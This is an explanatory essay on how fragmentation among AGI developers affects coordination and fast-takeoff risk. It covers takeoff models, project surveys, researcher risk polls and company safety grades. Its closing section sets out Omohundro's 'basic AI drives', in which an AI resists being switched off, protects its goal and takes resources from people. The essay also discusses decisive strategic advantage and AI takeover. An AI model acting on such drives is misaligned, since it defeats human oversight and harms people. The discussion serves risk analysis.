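# Fragmentation among AGI projects: its effect on coordination and on the risk of fast takeoff

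## What is a fragmented AGI field, and what is a fast takeoff?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Separate organisations are trying to build it, each with its own staff, computing power and plans, and they disagree about how dangerous it would be. A project is one of these organisations or a unit inside one, and frontier projects are the few whose models are at or near the best in the world. Fragmentation is the division of AGI development among projects that do not share decisions, knowledge or beliefs about risk.

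How much the division matters depends largely on how quickly AI improves after a project builds AGI. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. It might take decades, leaving time for laws, treaties and second attempts, or it might take weeks.

### Friendly AI and aligned AI

In the early 2000s, people who worried about the dangers of advanced AI talked about "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on these dangers, tried to work out what design would produce a benevolent machine in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). KurzweilAI's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. The usual term now is "aligned AI", and the work of making AI aligned is called "alignment".

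Some writers use "aligned" more narrowly, for an AI that does what its developer wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separates the two senses in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). The "control problem" is how to design AI that does what its designers intend, and the "political problem" is how to get whoever holds such AI to use it for the common good. An AI that faithfully served a dictator would solve the control problem but not the political one. With one developer, you might hope to settle whose intentions count before anything gets built, but a dozen developers would have a dozen sets of intentions.

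### From Good's explosion to Bostrom's clock

The idea that AI progress might become runaway goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) starts from the claim that human survival depends on the early building of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Vernor Vinge's essay on the singularity quotes in full.

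The loop in Good's argument is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Good's argument doesn't specify how long each turn of the loop takes. It could be an afternoon or ten years, though the word "explosion" suggests the faster case.

Half a century later Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added the clock. Takeoff begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult human in general ability, and it ends when the machine is vastly more capable than all of humanity put together. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long that takes:

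- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments can try one approach, see it fail and try another. Nations that fear an arms race have time to negotiate.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People can respond, but mostly with the institutions and tools they already have.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days (a later chapter stretches this to weeks). The outcome then depends almost entirely on preparations somebody made beforehand.

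Definitions of "fast takeoff" still vary. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, keeps the narrow meaning in its textbook, where a fast takeoff takes days or even hours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, describes a slower process, predicting that AI able to replace human researchers will compress decades of scientific and technical progress into years or months. For coordination, the important distinction is whether institutions can act while the takeoff is under way. A legislature starting from nothing will rarely pass a serious law in ten weeks, and rival states will not agree a treaty in that time. So "fast takeoff" here means one that lasts days to months, which includes the faster end of Bostrom's moderate class.

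Why would anyone expect it to be fast? Bostrom writes the speed of the climb as a fraction:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence. $O$ is "optimization power", the amount of skilled design effort going into improving the system, and $R$ is "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. Nobody has units for any of these, so the equation is a way of organising one's thoughts and can't be used to predict a date. It becomes useful when $O$ is split by where the effort comes from:

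$$O = O_{\text{system}} + O_{\text{project}} + O_{\text{world}}$$

At first, people do nearly all the work of improving the AI. Some are inside the project, and others are elsewhere, publishing ideas and making better chips that the project can use. As the AI gets more capable, it contributes more. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point where the AI contributes more than all these people combined. After that, every gain in its ability adds directly to the effort behind the next gain.

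Suppose steady outside effort doubles an AI system's ability every 18 months, and that the system's recalcitrance, or difficulty of improvement, falls as its ability rises ($R = 1/I$). At the crossover, the AI's own effort equals the outside effort, which doubles the total. From there, its ability doubles in 7.5 months and reaches a thousand times its crossover level in just under 18 months. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration. If recalcitrance stayed constant, growth would be exponential, and if it rose steeply enough, there might be no explosion.

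The argument had doubters from the start. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, set out the argument's steps in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) and did not think they held. She used Google as an example. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its own staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is very weak. To get near crossover, a project has to produce most of its own inputs, and Grace found it hard to picture Google or anyone else doing that.

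The crossover is easier to picture now. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A company whose product does its research is producing a large part of its own inputs, which removes one reason for thinking the crossover is remote. It doesn't show how steep recalcitrance is after the crossover, and the statement describes the size of the acceleration as hard to predict.

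### When, how fast, and how many

People who argue about takeoff often really disagree about when AGI will arrive, which is a separate question from how fast progress will be afterwards. Someone could consistently think that AGI is fifty years away and that takeoff will then last a week. I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century. None was, which counts against his dates but is little evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

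A fast takeoff can involve one project or several. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, distinguishes "local" from "distributed" intelligence explosions. Suppose a takeoff lasts three months. In a local one, a single project goes through it and becomes very powerful while its rivals stay roughly where they were. In a distributed one, five projects might go through it together, borrowing from each other every week, and all five become very powerful. Outside institutions have no time to respond in either case.

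The number of projects that go through takeoff at the same time depends, though, on how long takeoff lasts compared with the lead, meaning the time a follower needs to reach the leading project's current level. Bostrom argues that if takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and for anything in between, either outcome is possible. Frontier companies are currently some months apart, which is much longer than a two-week takeoff but only a small fraction of a twenty-year one.

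A project with a large enough lead might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". This requires much more than being ahead. The standard test case is the United States in the years after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one commenter suggested that a ruthless America could have used its few bombs, built more and dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a great deal of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and was unlikely to have collapsed after losing a few cities. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group would have found domination much harder. The disagreement can't be settled by experiment, but it does show that a monopoly on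 the most important weapon of the age may still fall short of a decisive advantage.

An outcome is unipolar if one actor controls the most advanced AI, and multipolar if several actors of comparable strength do. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein focus on AIs that pursue power for themselves, so they count how many superintelligent AIs end up shaping the future, whoever built them. The two counts can differ, for example if one company loses control of several AIs that then compete with each other. A multipolar outcome doesn't have to mean permanent rivalry. Several powers could bind themselves to common rules with real enforcement, and Bostrom would call the result a singleton, a world with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top.

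### Three ways for a field to be divided

"Fragmented" can also mean several things, and a field may be fragmented in one sense and hardly at all in another.

Organisational fragmentation depends on how many groups make their own decisions, so headcount is a poor guide to it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, by Bostrom's figures, most of them construction workers and building operators. It was one project because the US military directed it, whereas two independent start-ups of ten people each are two projects.

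Fragmentation of knowledge concerns which projects learn of which advances. Bostrom observed in 2017 that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code, and that staff and interns carried ideas between employers. Spillover is the spread of one project's advances to others, whether by these routes or by theft. The four companies made decisions separately but learned much the same things at about the same time.

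Fragmentation of belief concerns who thinks AGI is dangerous. *Pacing the Frontier* is the best available example of how people can share that belief without making decisions together. Its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, three companies that compete hard for customers and staff. They all signed the same sentence about a "real risk" that AI capabilities accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control the systems. Several rival chief executives went on to call for a slower pace that September. Much of the field's leadership therefore agrees on the danger, but every company still sets its own schedule. The signatories attribute this to intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The document is limited evidence of unity, because it represents only the people who signed it, and they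 ask the US government to support tools for pacing development without asking anybody to stop now.

Conversely, a single national project might employ scientists who disagree bitterly about the risk, but it would still develop AGI at a single pace.

Only organisational fragmentation is easy to put a number on. A bare count of projects misleads, because it treats a giant and a garage as equals. Political scientists have the same trouble with parties in a parliament, and their solution carries over. Give each project $i$ a share $s_i$ of the field and compute

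$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The effective number of projects is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares. Four equal projects give 4. Shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent give $1/(0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625)$, or about 2.7, because the field is a little more concentrated than it would be with three equal projects. If the two smaller projects merge, the number falls to 2.

Calculating the effective number requires choosing what the shares measure. Computing power is a natural choice, but staff or spending would give different results. Small projects barely affect the effective number. Suppose ten newcomers with 1 percent each enter the field above and the original three shrink in proportion. The bare count rises from 3 to 13, but the effective number rises only from about 2.7 to 3.3. That seems right for judging who might dominate, but much less suitable if the fear is that one careless project,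 of any size, goes ahead without safeguards.

### The puzzle

Bostrom's 2017 paper supposes that making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest of it is finished. A project with a year's lead can do that work and still finish first, but a project with a month's lead risks losing to a competitor that skips it. With more competitors, it is more likely that at least one would skip the work, and harder for all of them to agree not to.

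Close competition among AGI projects may leave none of them able to slow down, but it also makes it less likely that one developer becomes powerful enough to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Preventing that outcome was a founding motive of OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of its founders, argued in 2015, in words Bostrom quotes, that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

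## Who is trying to build AGI, and how many of them fear a bad outcome?

The risk from one careless project depends on how many projects there are and how many of them take the danger seriously. Fifty careful projects might be safer than three if one of the three dismisses the danger. Surveys have covered concern about a bad outcome unevenly since 2009, and have tracked the projects since 2017.

### A field the size of a conference

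Few academics in the 2000s were trying to build AGI, and many thought it couldn't be done. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) cites a 2006 poll that asked AI academics when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% answered "never" and another 41% answered "more than 50 years". More hopeful researchers had their own conference series, and Goertzel and colleagues surveyed 21 attendees of its 2009 meeting, AGI-09, in Washington.

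Eleven of the 21 worked in universities, and six of those were PhD students. Most of the others did research at small AI organisations, information technology firms or large corporations, and one was a patent attorney. The sample was tiny, though few people worked in the field.

The survey asked participants how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if an open-source project, the US military, or a private company built the first AGI that could pass as human in conversation. Four people put the chance above 60% whoever built it. The rest "diverged wildly", and only four gave the same estimate for all three builders, so most of them thought it mattered who built it first. Some feared the AGI itself, while others feared the people who would control it.

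When asked about funding, several participants wanted modest sums spread over many groups with different approaches, and opposed a single crash programme on the model of the Manhattan Project. They thought this would lead to more progress, because earlier well-funded efforts built around one idea had failed. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives 2040 as the median date by which participants saw an even chance of a machine passing the conversation test.

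In 2011 and 2012, the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts and asked them for the probability of human extinction given "badly done" AI, which he defined as AGI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved harmless. Even on that assumption, most respondents seem to have found extinction implausible, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Brandon Rohrer put the probability under 1%, and Pat Hayes said zero and called the idea ludicrous. Michael Dyer was the exception, and thought people were certain to lose their dominance and would survive only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them.

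Kruel's interviewees included four leaders of AGI projects, Rohrer, Pei Wang, John Laird and Kristinn Thórisson. Wang doubted that a probability made sense here. *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, from the Icelandic research institute IIIM, introduced Laird's and Thórisson's replies as helping to dispel concerns. Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the AGI-09 survey and also led an AGI project, rejected what he called the "Scary Idea" that AGI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless someone had specially designed it not to.

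The two sets of answers conflict less than they seem to, because a "negative outcome" can include a military using AGI to oppress people, which is much easier to believe in than extinction. But the answers show that in about 2010 most of the people building AGI were not frightened of it. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, began their 2012–13 poll from the same observation, that some circles were concerned about superintelligence and others ignored it.

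### Forty-five projects, then seventy-two

Earlier surveys had described notable AGI designs. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to find every active project and to identify the goals of each and how careful its developers were. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank that published the survey, Baum searched 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings and two online lists, and ran many keyword searches. The search found 45 projects in 30 countries.

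*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. It repeated an earlier survey and also drew on the company database Crunchbase, the code-sharing site GitHub, and suggestions from that survey's readers.

Nearly all of the 60% increase in the count between 2017 and 2020 came from better searching. Using the new methods, Fitzgerald and colleagues found at least 70 projects that were active in 2017. By 2020, 13 of those had stopped and 15 new ones had started. With only the old methods, they would have found 46 projects in 2020, one more than Baum found in 2017. Both surveys' totals are lower bounds.

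Most of the 72 projects were very small. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Only four were large, with roughly 50 people or more: DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss-based efforts to simulate the brain, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. If the survey's five size classes averaged 3, 10, 22, 40 and 100 people, the effective number of projects, by headcount, was about 23. If the four large projects averaged 300 people instead of 100, it was about 10. So even in 2020 the field was much less divided than the count of 72 suggests, though how much less depends on the size of the few largest projects.

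Thirty-two projects were led from the United States, five from China and four from Britain. Private companies hosted 39, universities 15 and governments three (a few projects were based at two of these types of institution). Nine had military connections, mostly grants for basic research, and the survey found no public evidence that any military was pursuing AGI for strategic advantage.

Thirty-eight projects stated benefiting humanity as a goal, and 26 stated advancing knowledge. Only three mentioned profit, although companies owned 45 of the projects.

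The projects were also more connected than rivals usually are. Marcus Hutter, who led the AIXI project, was on leave at DeepMind. DeepMind and OpenAI worked together on safety research. Twenty projects spanned more than one country, and six operated in both the United States and China. Fitzgerald and colleagues interpreted these ties as signs of a community partly working towards common goals, whereas the literature often assumed a race. However, the newly discovered projects had fewer such ties, and most kept their code private.

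What about safety? The survey sorted projects into four groups:

| Engagement on safety | Meaning | Projects in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Dedicated work on making AGI safe | 18 |
| Moderate | Acknowledges the issue, no dedicated work | 12 |
| Dismissive | Argues that the concern is wrong | 4 |
| Unspecified | Not enough public information to judge | 38 |

Only a quarter of projects did identifiable safety work, and the share was almost the same in 2017 (16 of 70). Projects rarely dismissed safety concerns outright, but they usually said nothing about them. Companies did slightly better than universities, with 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects at least acknowledging the concerns, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones. Two of the newly found companies, Monad and Susaro, granted that AGI might be risky but thought this implausible if people built it correctly.

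### What public documents leave out

Fitzgerald and colleagues relied entirely on published material, mostly in English, and acknowledged that a project may do more or less safety work than its public statements suggest. Their "active" label is also somewhat less reassuring than it sounds, because it included projects that did some safety work while arguing that the usual concerns were misguided.

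A search can't find projects that have no public presence. The 2020 search found six that had existed in 2017 but weren't public that year, so the researchers guessed that about six more were hidden in 2020. A search would also miss a classified military programme.

Fitzgerald and colleagues deliberately left out groups that did only deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, unless the group itself claimed to be building AGI. Deep learning was already too popular to survey one group at a time. The choice was reasonable, but it is the most important omission because deep learning went on to produce today's frontier models. Of nine leading AI companies that outside reviewers graded in 2026, only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta (then Facebook) had a project on the 2020 list. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not exist yet.

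Most of the important AGI projects were replaced by others within six years, so regulation based on a fixed list of projects could soon be outdated.

### The field in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now make the strongest publicly available models, and Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, are trying to catch up. Many people, including the reviewers below, still call SpaceXAI by its older name, xAI. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta all had new models out in July 2026. OpenAI had first limited its model to trusted partners at the US government's request, so that officials could assess it. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models because of their cyberattack capabilities. Companies still build the models, but governments now have a role in AGI development, which they hardly had in 2020.

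The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, are some months behind. They release many of their models with open weights, as does France's Mistral, so anyone can download and run them. These releases affect the count of projects because they give every small group a strong model to start from. No one can recall an open-weight model if it turns out to be dangerous.

Veterans of the big companies have also founded start-ups. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI, is chief scientist at one of them, Thinking Machines, and signed the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, left to start a company taking a different approach to machine intelligence. The two men disagree sharply about the danger, and such disagreement is fairly common among the new entrants.

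The number of AGI projects depends on how far behind the leaders a project can be and still count. Three are at the front, perhaps ten are within reach of it, and nobody has properly counted the many projects further behind.

### What people say

A worried researcher may work for a company with no safety plan, and a company with an excellent plan may not follow it. So what people say, what companies publish and what outsiders find when they check deserve separate attention.

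The most quoted figures on researchers' opinions come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One version of its question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction.

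Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), refused to take part in the survey, to which roughly 20,000 researchers were invited. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that asking them promoted the idea that AI is an existential threat.

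O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) share that objection in *What are AI researchers worried about?* and asked a different question. In mid-2024 they asked AI researchers around the world, in an open question, what one thing worried them most about AI. Their dataset has 4,260 responses, and they believe the survey is the largest of its kind. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. 87% of researchers said that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks.

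These results are compatible with the 2023 survey. Someone can think there is a 5% chance that AI ends human civilisation and still worry most about fake videos, because a top worry reflects how likely and how close a harm seems, as well as how bad it would be. The 3% figure also depends on the categories, since worries about "alignment and control" were counted separately, at 4%, and another 4% feared that AI would concentrate power in a few hands. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

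Both surveys may be skewed by who chose to respond. O'Donovan and colleagues sent 99,516 invitations, and about 4% of the people they contacted were included in the data. Critics suspect that Grace's survey overstates worry and O'Donovan's understates it, which would happen if worried researchers were more likely to answer the first and unworried researchers the second. More than three-quarters of O'Donovan's respondents also worked in universities or research organisations. Their opinions are informative about the profession, but they do not decide how fast frontier companies move.

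Opinion may also have moved since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result can't be read as a rise from a 5% median, because the question was about policy and someone might want a slowdown for other reasons, such as jobs.

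Leaders of the field have openly expressed concern since at least May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Personal estimates of the probability of "doom" still cover nearly the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25%, Elon Musk at 10–30%, and LeCun below 0.01%. These people don't all mean the same thing by "doom", but differences in definition can't fully explain a thousandfold gap.

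On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", Coxon added in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press.

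Others then voiced their fears in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten, an estimate that was reported around the world (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). He did not think that current models were the danger. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the risk at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI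 replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to.

People who volunteer an opinion on extinction are not a random sample, so their views may not be representative. But Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable start-ups in the world to say this, which makes it hard to dismiss such warnings as a sales pitch, as many people did with the 2023 statement.

### The case against worrying

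In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. They said humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals competing for status and mates, and that machines, which didn't evolve, won't have it unless somebody builds it in. LeCun has also long argued that current language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence, and that engineers will make AI safe as they made jet engines safe, by improving it over many versions.

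The usual reply is that an AI could be dangerous without wanting power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches you off. The jet-engine analogy also assumes that early failures are survivable, which believers in a fast takeoff deny. LeCun's optimism therefore depends a good deal on takeoff being slow.

His doubts about current methods used to have wide support. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That position became harder to hold once AI companies began planning to automate their own research.

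Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objects more to the people who worry about AI than to the worry itself. At a Paris technology conference in 2025, he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and described Amodei as believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang thinks the safe way to develop AI is in the open, where others can inspect it. Talk of danger can indeed serve companies that want fewer competitors, but Huang sells chips to most of those competitors and would lose a great deal from a slowdown, so both sides have a commercial interest in the argument.

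Many working researchers have a simpler reason: they expect the trouble to come from people. One of O'Donovan's respondents wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", but feared what humans would do with much stupider systems. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers treat AI as a "normal" technology whose harms depend on how people deploy it. This is a real disagreement about priorities, but it is a weak argument that AGI would be safe, since the respondent was not talking about AGI.

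### What companies publish

The standard published plan is a safety framework, in which a company lists the dangerous abilities its models might acquire, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, reviewed nine companies' plans in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral had not.

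Reviewers thought the existing frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds or properly independent audits. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear whether anyone other than the executives could halt a release. xAI had no procedure connecting a failed test to a deployment decision.

This happened despite broad agreement about good practice. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, an earlier survey of 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society, found that 98% agreed companies should assess risks before deployment and let third parties audit their models.

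Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged in some form to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. By mid-2026 all four had weakened or dropped those pledges, and the Future of Life Institute notes that some companies had made theirs conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it.

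In China the companies publish less and leave more to the state. The index's reviewers attributed the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely to Chinese regulation, and described deferring to government guidance on highly advanced AI as "complete passivity". That may be a little harsh, because a company's voluntary framework adds less than it would in America if the state decides what the company may release. Z.ai was more open than its peers and built some safety research into its products, and Alibaba disclosed more than the other two about its models' tendency to misbehave. But outsiders have very little evidence of what any of the three would do with a dangerous model. China also distrusts American motives. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called September's American slowdown proposals a "Cold War tactic".

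The leaders of Mistral, the leading AI company in the European Union, consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, even though the EU has the most developed AI law. This is some evidence against the idea that regulation makes AI companies more concerned about risk.

### What outside graders find

Seven experts graded the nine companies on 37 indicators for the index. They used the US school scale, in which an A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0.

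| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Score | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
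| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F | F |

The final column, "existential safety", is the one that bears on AGI, because it covers a company's preparations for keeping very advanced systems under control. No company scored above a D+, and six of the nine failed. The leading companies had made some constructive efforts, such as OpenAI's call for institutions able to slow development, but panellists judged these efforts "entirely inadequate".

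The three companies that failed overall came from the United States, China and France, so nationality predicts a company's result less than one might guess. Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–30%, yet reviewers found no evidence that his company, xAI, had a meaningful safety team.

The grades have their own biases. One panellist, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 extinction statement, so the panel included someone already worried about the risk. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and a company that publishes little will score badly on those whatever it does in private. The index is better evidence of how the companies rank than of whether a C+ is good enough.

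Testing the models themselves avoids some of these problems. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) reported large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models behaving worst.

That result counts against the simple form of Huang's claim that openness brings safety. The developers best known for open weights also have some of the worst grades. They might reply that outsiders can study and repair an open model, which is true if the outsiders get to it before someone misuses it.

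### The dispute over Anthropic

Anthropic has the highest grade, but in November 2026 it attracted the harshest statement. Its founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, and its argument has changed little since. It holds that powerful AI is probably coming whatever any one developer does, so it is better to have people who worry about it at the frontier than to leave the frontier to people who don't. In its view, a careful company with strong models can study how those models go wrong, show customers and governments that safeguards are practical, and take part in discussions about the rules.

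The Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement that Amodei signed. On 18 November it published a new statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to give up its unilateral commitment to pause. Over 1,000 people signed within a week.

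The index partly supports each side. Anthropic led in five of the six domains, roughly as you would hope from a company founded on being careful. But its D+ for existential safety was no better than OpenAI's, and the reviewers' first recommendation was to reverse the February decision.

Most of the argument is about what would have happened without Anthropic. If the other companies would have reached the same point at about the same time, a somewhat safer competitor is a gain. If Anthropic's success pushed them to hurry, it should be compared with the slower field that would otherwise exist, and a good grade relative to today's rivals doesn't show that its presence is a gain. The lost pledge weakens the company's case because part of the point of having worried people at the frontier was that they would stop when others wouldn't, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop alone.

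### More worried, but not more alike

At the time of Kruel's interviews, the leaders of AGI projects tended to find extinction implausible. Several chief executives of frontier projects now give extinction, or something close to it, a probability high enough that an airliner with the same risk of crashing would be grounded. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, as Cheng (2026) describes in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. Concern is greatest at the American companies nearest the frontier and much weaker, at least in public, among academics and the makers of open-weight models.

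Fear of a bad outcome hasn't made the projects behave alike. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, four saw their grades fall, one improved and three stayed the same. The top grade was C+ both times, but the bottom fell from D- to F, so the gap between the best and the worst widened as the warnings grew louder. The clearest case of companies acting alike is that the four with the highest grades all retreated from promises to pause.

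## Must safety be designed in, and by every project?

Only a quarter of the projects in the 2020 survey did identifiable safety work. That would matter little if AGI turned out friendly without special effort, but if safety takes deliberate work, every project that skips it is a danger. The size of that danger depends on whether a single unsafe AGI could be disastrous for everyone.

### The case that friendliness needs designing

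The best-known early statement of the case is "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (Yudkowsky 2006), a chapter that circulated in draft before Oxford University Press published it in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. It opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. In particular, they tend to imagine an AI as a sort of person, with human kindness or spite. Yudkowsky expected that an AI would have neither unless somebody put it there, and that it might kill people simply because it had another use for their atoms.

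The argument depends on three premises. An AI's goals don't improve just because it becomes more capable, most goals give a capable AI reasons to gather resources and resist interference, and only a small share of possible goals would be good for people.

Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an AI of almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. A chess program, for example, can improve without any ability to judge whether chess is worthwhile. Many people resist this idea because they expect a highly intelligent being to see that cruelty is wrong. Ben Goertzel thought they might be right, and that enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connectedness with the universe, but he was no surer of this than of its opposite. The thesis is only about what is possible and would still be true if every AI ever built were kind, so it can't support a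 prediction of disaster by itself.

The premise about resources and interference comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, described tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI would have "unless explicitly counteracted". A ten-minute conference version of the argument, which Omohundro (2009) published as *AGI-08 Talk*, used the example of a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess:

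- Better software would help it win more games from then on, so it has a reason to improve itself.
- If an improvement accidentally changed its goal, it would spend the future on something other than chess, so it has a reason to protect the goal.
- It wins no games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone reaching the switch.
- More computers and energy would mean more and better chess, and nothing in its goal counts against taking them from people.

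Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that an AI will protect its goals. Two are unusual cases, such as a goal that refers to its own stored value. The third matters more when there are several AGIs, because an AI might deliberately give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to deter them.

Omohundro argues from economics that an AI would come to have a single, well-defined goal. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting fuel, and a travel agent could charge them for every leg. An AI that can rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies and end up acting as if it were maximising a utility function, which is a single numerical score for outcomes.

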